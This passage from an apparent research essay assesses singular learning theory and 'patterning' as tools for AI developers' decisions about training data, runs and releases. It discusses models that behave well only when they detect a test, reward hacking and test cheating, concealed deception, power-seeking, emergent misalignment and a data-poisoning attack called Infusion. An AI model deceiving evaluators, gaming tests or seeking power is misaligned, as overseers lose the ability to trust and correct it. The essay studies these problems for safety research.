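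A case in which the singularities change the decision would set singular learning theory apart. Researchers could build a network with a backup, like the one in the example, and use each method to choose which training data to remove to eliminate the unwanted behavior. The results from influence functions would depend on the constant the researchers added to the Hessian, and removing components one at a time would reveal nothing. If removing the data chosen by sampling the posterior eliminated the behavior and removing the data chosen by the other methods did not, developers would have a reason to spend the extra compute on sampling.

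## What developers have acted on and what stands in the way of wider use

There is no known case of an AI developer stopping a training run, changing its data or holding back a model because of a learning coefficient or a susceptibility, but the search for one was shallow. One web search for singular learning theory and learning coefficients in developers' system cards, the reports that companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks, returned no developer document that mentions either. The search did not cover Meta or look separately for patterning. The system cards, safety frameworks and research pages of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not read one by one, so a mention in an appendix could have been missed. Companies also keep some of their methods private. A developer could therefore have used these methods, but none has prominently said so.

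Better evidence comes from Resolution, which said in its 2026 launch announcement that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet made the transition to "affecting how deep learning works at frontier scale". Its founders include the leaders of Timaeus, so the statement covers their own work, and they would have had every reason to announce a success. The reward-model experiment doesn't contradict the statement, because its model had 9 billion parameters, far below frontier scale.

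### A dataset missing from Claude 4

Proponents hope to inform decisions like the one Anthropic made after a training mistake. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, a podcast interview with Hoogland and Murfet, the host Nathan Labenz recalls that Anthropic accidentally left a dataset out of Claude 4's training. The dataset was meant to teach the model to refuse harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users interact with it. Without the dataset, the model followed such prompts. Anthropic found the problem in behavioral tests and patched it. By Labenz's account, the company did this without retraining from the stage where the dataset belonged. Someone at Anthropic told him that the company was confident it had recovered the dataset's benefit anyway.

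Labenz hopes that measurements during training could catch such mistakes earlier. This one would be hard to catch with the LLC, because the LLC curve would have lacked a change it should have shown, and nobody could tell that without a curve from a correct run. Comparing the lists of planned and loaded datasets would have caught the same mistake with little effort.

### Decisions by funders and researchers

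The program has had more influence on people who don't train frontier models. The largest decision is a grant of up to $160 million to Resolution from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs, so the grant will not pay for a frontier model to try patterning on.

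The grant is weak evidence about whether singular learning theory works. It pays for a portfolio that also includes scalable oversight and game theory, and much of Resolution's case for it rests on using AI systems to speed up alignment research. A funder can also sensibly back work that will probably fail, if success would be valuable enough.

OpenAI has also funded independent alignment research. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI's Alignment Team ran before some of its members helped to found Resolution. The grant does not show that OpenAI would change its own training runs, or that it is interested in singular learning theory in particular, since the fund is broad.

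Researchers have acted on these measurements only in experiments. Wang and Murfet chose training strings by their susceptibilities, and Wang and colleagues reweighted 74,508 preference pairs. In both cases, the researchers who made the measurements also decided how to use them, and no product depended on the result.

Patterning is hard to do without a developer's involvement, because it requires a model's parameters, its training data and the ability to retrain it. For a closed frontier model, only the developer has all three. Resolution acknowledges that joining an AI company would have made it easier to get access to models and training details. It chose independence partly so that it could speak out if it found alignment harder than the companies hoped.

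### Behavior that no test elicits

Patterning needs an observable that changes when the behavior does. RM-Bench supplied one for style bias, but Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy and reward hacking (collecting reward in ways the developer didn't intend) to be harder to specify, because both overlap with signs of real quality. If a user says that 7 × 8 is 56, the sycophantic answer and the correct answer are the same, so a target that penalized all agreement would make the model worse at arithmetic.

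Wang and colleagues suggest comparing more and less sycophantic datasets, which would work for a flaw that people can recognize in an answer. But if a model misbehaves only under a condition that nobody has thought of, no benchmark contains that condition and no row of the susceptibility matrix corresponds to it. A developer therefore cannot specify removing the misbehavior as part of the target.

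Wang and Murfet propose targets that refer to a model's internals instead of its answers. One target is for the model's computations to be similar on two sets of data. This might help with a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Researchers would collect prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use, then choose training data that make the attention heads respond to both in the same way. They would not need any examples of misbehavior.

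Developers would still need to know how the model recognizes a test. If it relies on a cue that appears equally often in both sets of prompts, the target does not affect its use of that cue. Some internal differences are also harmless, since it is reasonable for a model to process an exam question differently from small talk. Wang and Murfet think this kind of specification may be easier than describing good behavior through training data alone, but they have not tested it on a safety problem.

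They argue for measuring susceptibilities because a pattern such as deception may appear in many training examples, most of which look harmless. Deleting only the obvious ones could leave the pattern in place. With a suitable observable, researchers might use susceptibilities to find the rest.

### When a model writes its own training data

The patterning experiments used a fixed set of training examples, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts. If a developer lowers the weight of certain attempts, the model changes and produces different ones, so the old weights apply to attempts it no longer makes.

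For example, suppose a coding model cheats on its tests in one attempt out of 1,000, and each round of training doubles that rate because cheating earns reward. After seven rounds, it cheats in about 13% of attempts. A developer who measured susceptibilities on 1,000 attempts at the start would have about one example of cheating to work with, but if she waited until she had plenty, the habit would already be established.

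A developer could put weights on the tasks instead, because the list of tasks doesn't change when the model does. The extension of the theory to regret, which the gridworld experiment tested, gives her a quantity to measure. Wang and Murfet use the same extension to speculate about power-seeking. Gaining resources helps in many environments, so a policy of gaining them may be simpler to represent than the best policy for each task. The posterior could then favor that policy even if its regret is higher. In principle, patterning would find tasks that make such a policy more complex.

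Wang and colleagues want to choose preference pairs for training a reward model by their effect on the language model that is later trained against it. But a pair affects the language model only through the reward model and then a reinforcement learning run. The covariances in their experiment measure only the pairs' effect on the reward model, and nobody has shown how to extend the calculation through reinforcement learning to the language model.

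### Large steps and expensive retraining

The useful changes to the data so far have been too large for patterning's formula to be reliable. This was tolerable for style bias because RM-Bench had a category of prompts that exposed the worst side effect. A mistake in a target meant to reduce deception could be harder to see. Training might lower the measured deception by making the model better at concealing it, which would look like success on the benchmark.

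Taking smaller steps and measuring again after each would be safer but would multiply the compute needed. Ten rounds on the reward model would take about 20,000 chip-hours plus ten retrainings.

The method currently takes too much compute to use on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Measuring takes about 400 forward passes per example, while training takes about as much compute as three, so measuring a whole pretraining dataset would take over 100 times as much compute as training on it. Wang and Murfet suggest measuring only part of the data, or changing the data only during short critical periods and relying on ordinary training for the rest. Post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's conduct, uses much less data and is the more realistic place to start. Resolution also expects a better understanding of deep learning to help there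 first.

Calculating the weights on a small model could save much of the compute, as it did within the Gemma family. But the weights can only help if the small model has the same flaw as the large one. Most reward models score long answers higher, whatever their size, but a behavior that requires planning or an awareness of being tested may not exist in a model small enough to measure with little compute.

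Developers can also spend their money on more data. Wang and colleagues describe the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, whose makers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. The best of these models scores 93.5% on RM-Bench's Hard split, compared with 56.6% for the patterned Gemma model. The comparison is unfair because patterning used far fewer pairs. A developer could combine the two approaches, but a company that can afford millions of new pairs has little reason to begin with susceptibilities.

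Any correction also has to survive later training and unfamiliar situations. In his AXRP interview, Murfet said some patterns in data are deeper than others because they explain more of it. He worried that reasoning and planning may rest on deep patterns, while the behavior that developers add through human feedback rests on shallow ones. When conditions change, the shallow structures might break first. He hoped singular learning theory would eventually provide a way to measure how robust a structure is, but said this work was at an early stage. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models at the end of retraining, so their results don't show how long the correction would last.

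### The same tool in the service of capabilities

Patterning can be used to make models less safe as well as safer. Reversing the sign of the target reverses every change to the weights, so the measurements that reduced style bias could also be used to strengthen it. Wang and colleagues mention a related method called Infusion, which also works backward from a chosen behavior, using influence functions to make small edits to training documents that would produce it. Its developers present it as an attack.

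A developer could also use these methods to make a model more capable. The observables in the reward-model experiment were benchmark losses, and losses on a programming or chemistry benchmark could be used in the same formula. The induction experiment already sped up the formation of a circuit for in-context learning, although the overall loss got worse.

Murfet said in 2024 that he remained very uncertain whether the theory's benefits for safety justify the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. His answer depends on whether AI progress will stall without some deep new insight. If so, a better theory of how data shape a network could supply that insight and bring dangerous systems closer; otherwise, the theory adds little to a danger that is coming anyway. He leaned toward going ahead because progress in capabilities had so far needed almost no theory, while he suspected that alignment did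 need it. He said he would have to reconsider if progress reached a plateau.

That argument is about understanding in general. Patterning is a procedure a company could apply directly, so it is more useful to compare it with the data-selection methods companies already have. Publishing patterning does little harm if it is no better than those methods at raising benchmark scores. If it is much better, companies will probably adopt it for capabilities before safety. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after reviewing its work for possible misuse.

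### A test on emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after a developer fine-tunes a model on narrowly harmful data. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, lists possible projects for Murfet and Hoogland's group. One is to find what fraction of the training data must be harmful code to cause emergent misalignment.

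A good answer would help a company that fine-tunes on outside data decide how strictly to filter it. A filter that leaves 5% harmful examples in the data is good enough if the danger begins at 25%, but not if it begins at 2%.

The free energy formula suggests what an answer might look like. Suppose a developer fine-tunes on n examples, of which a share p are insecure code and the rest are ordinary, harmless answers. A "narrow" solution writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well, while a "broad" solution misbehaves everywhere. Both fit the insecure code equally well. The broad solution has an extra loss of ε on the ordinary examples, and the narrow one has a coefficient higher by Δλ because it must distinguish the two situations. The posterior favors the broad solution when

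n(1 − p)·ε < Δλ·log n

If Δλ is 4 and ε is 0.005, both invented values, then with 10,000 examples the broad solution wins when fewer than about 7,400 are ordinary, which means a harmful share above 26%. With 20,000 examples, the limit is about 7,900 ordinary ones, so the harmful share has to exceed 60%. In this sketch, the number of ordinary examples matters much more than the share of harmful ones. An experiment with datasets of different sizes could test this against the view that only the share matters.

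The sketch omits a good deal. The coefficients would change with the data, and the model might learn neither solution if harmful examples are rare. The sketch also assumes that gradient descent reaches the solution on which the posterior concentrates. Levine calls whether this holds "a central open question", and this experiment would help answer it in a case that matters for safety.

Some findings also suggest that the picture of two competing solutions may be wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined how a model represented prompts before any harmful training. The closer a test prompt was to the center of the harmful training data in these representations, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also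 found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another. If misbehavior spreads gradually to similar prompts, there may be no single broad solution with a coefficient to measure.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that in most cases misalignment grew steadily as the loss on the harmful training data fell. Changing the learning schedule had little effect. Developers already have the training loss, so an LLC forecast would have to predict misalignment better than the loss does to be useful.

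*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that some harmful examples produce much more misalignment than others, and that approximations to influence functions can identify the more influential ones. Two datasets with the same share of harmful examples could therefore have different thresholds, and a forecast based on the share alone would be wrong for at least one of them.

In a decisive test, one team would estimate the losses and coefficients from a few pilot runs at one dataset size. It would then publish the thresholds it expects at other sizes and for other kinds of harmful data before anyone trains on them. Competing forecasts would use the training loss, Li and colleagues' distances and influence functions. The simplest would come from fine-tuning at two or three harmful shares and drawing a straight line between the results. A developer would have a reason to use the LLC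 forecast when setting a filter if it came closest on data that no team had seen, but not if the straight line did as well.

A brief search of preprints turned up no published attempt to make this prediction with singular learning theory. The search was too limited to rule one out.

### Four decisions a developer might make

Withholding a release requires the strongest evidence, because the model has usually passed its other tests. The developer described earlier, who withholds any model with more than a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, might start with an estimate of 1%. If a warning sign appears in half of all flawed models and in 5% of sound ones, seeing it raises her estimate to about 9%, so she would withhold the model. To learn those two rates, researchers would have to build many models with known hidden flaws, measure them alongside sound ones, and check that the result also holds for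 flaws that arise by accident. There are no known published rates like these for the LLC or for susceptibilities.

The LLC curves that Hoogland and colleagues published are still the most detailed evidence for deciding whether to stop a run. The table lists them alongside the evidence for the other decisions.

| Decision | Measurement needed | Best evidence so far | Has anyone acted on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
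| Stop a run | An LLC signal that comes before the unwanted behavior, with a known false-alarm rate | LLC curves that mark stages in small transformers, interpreted after training | No known case |
| Reweight the data | Susceptibilities for an observable that captures the behavior | A gain of 14.2 points on RM-Bench's Hard split by Wang and colleagues | Researchers have; no developer is known to have done so |
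| Change a setting | A forecast of which solution training will reach under each setting | Higher learning rates went with less severe grokking and a lower peak LLC in small networks | Researchers compared settings, but there is no known case of anyone choosing one from an LLC reading |
| Withhold a release | A reading that separates sound from flawed models when both pass the same tests | Different susceptibilities in parentheses networks that had learned different rules, which researchers had already told apart with a behavioral test | No known case |
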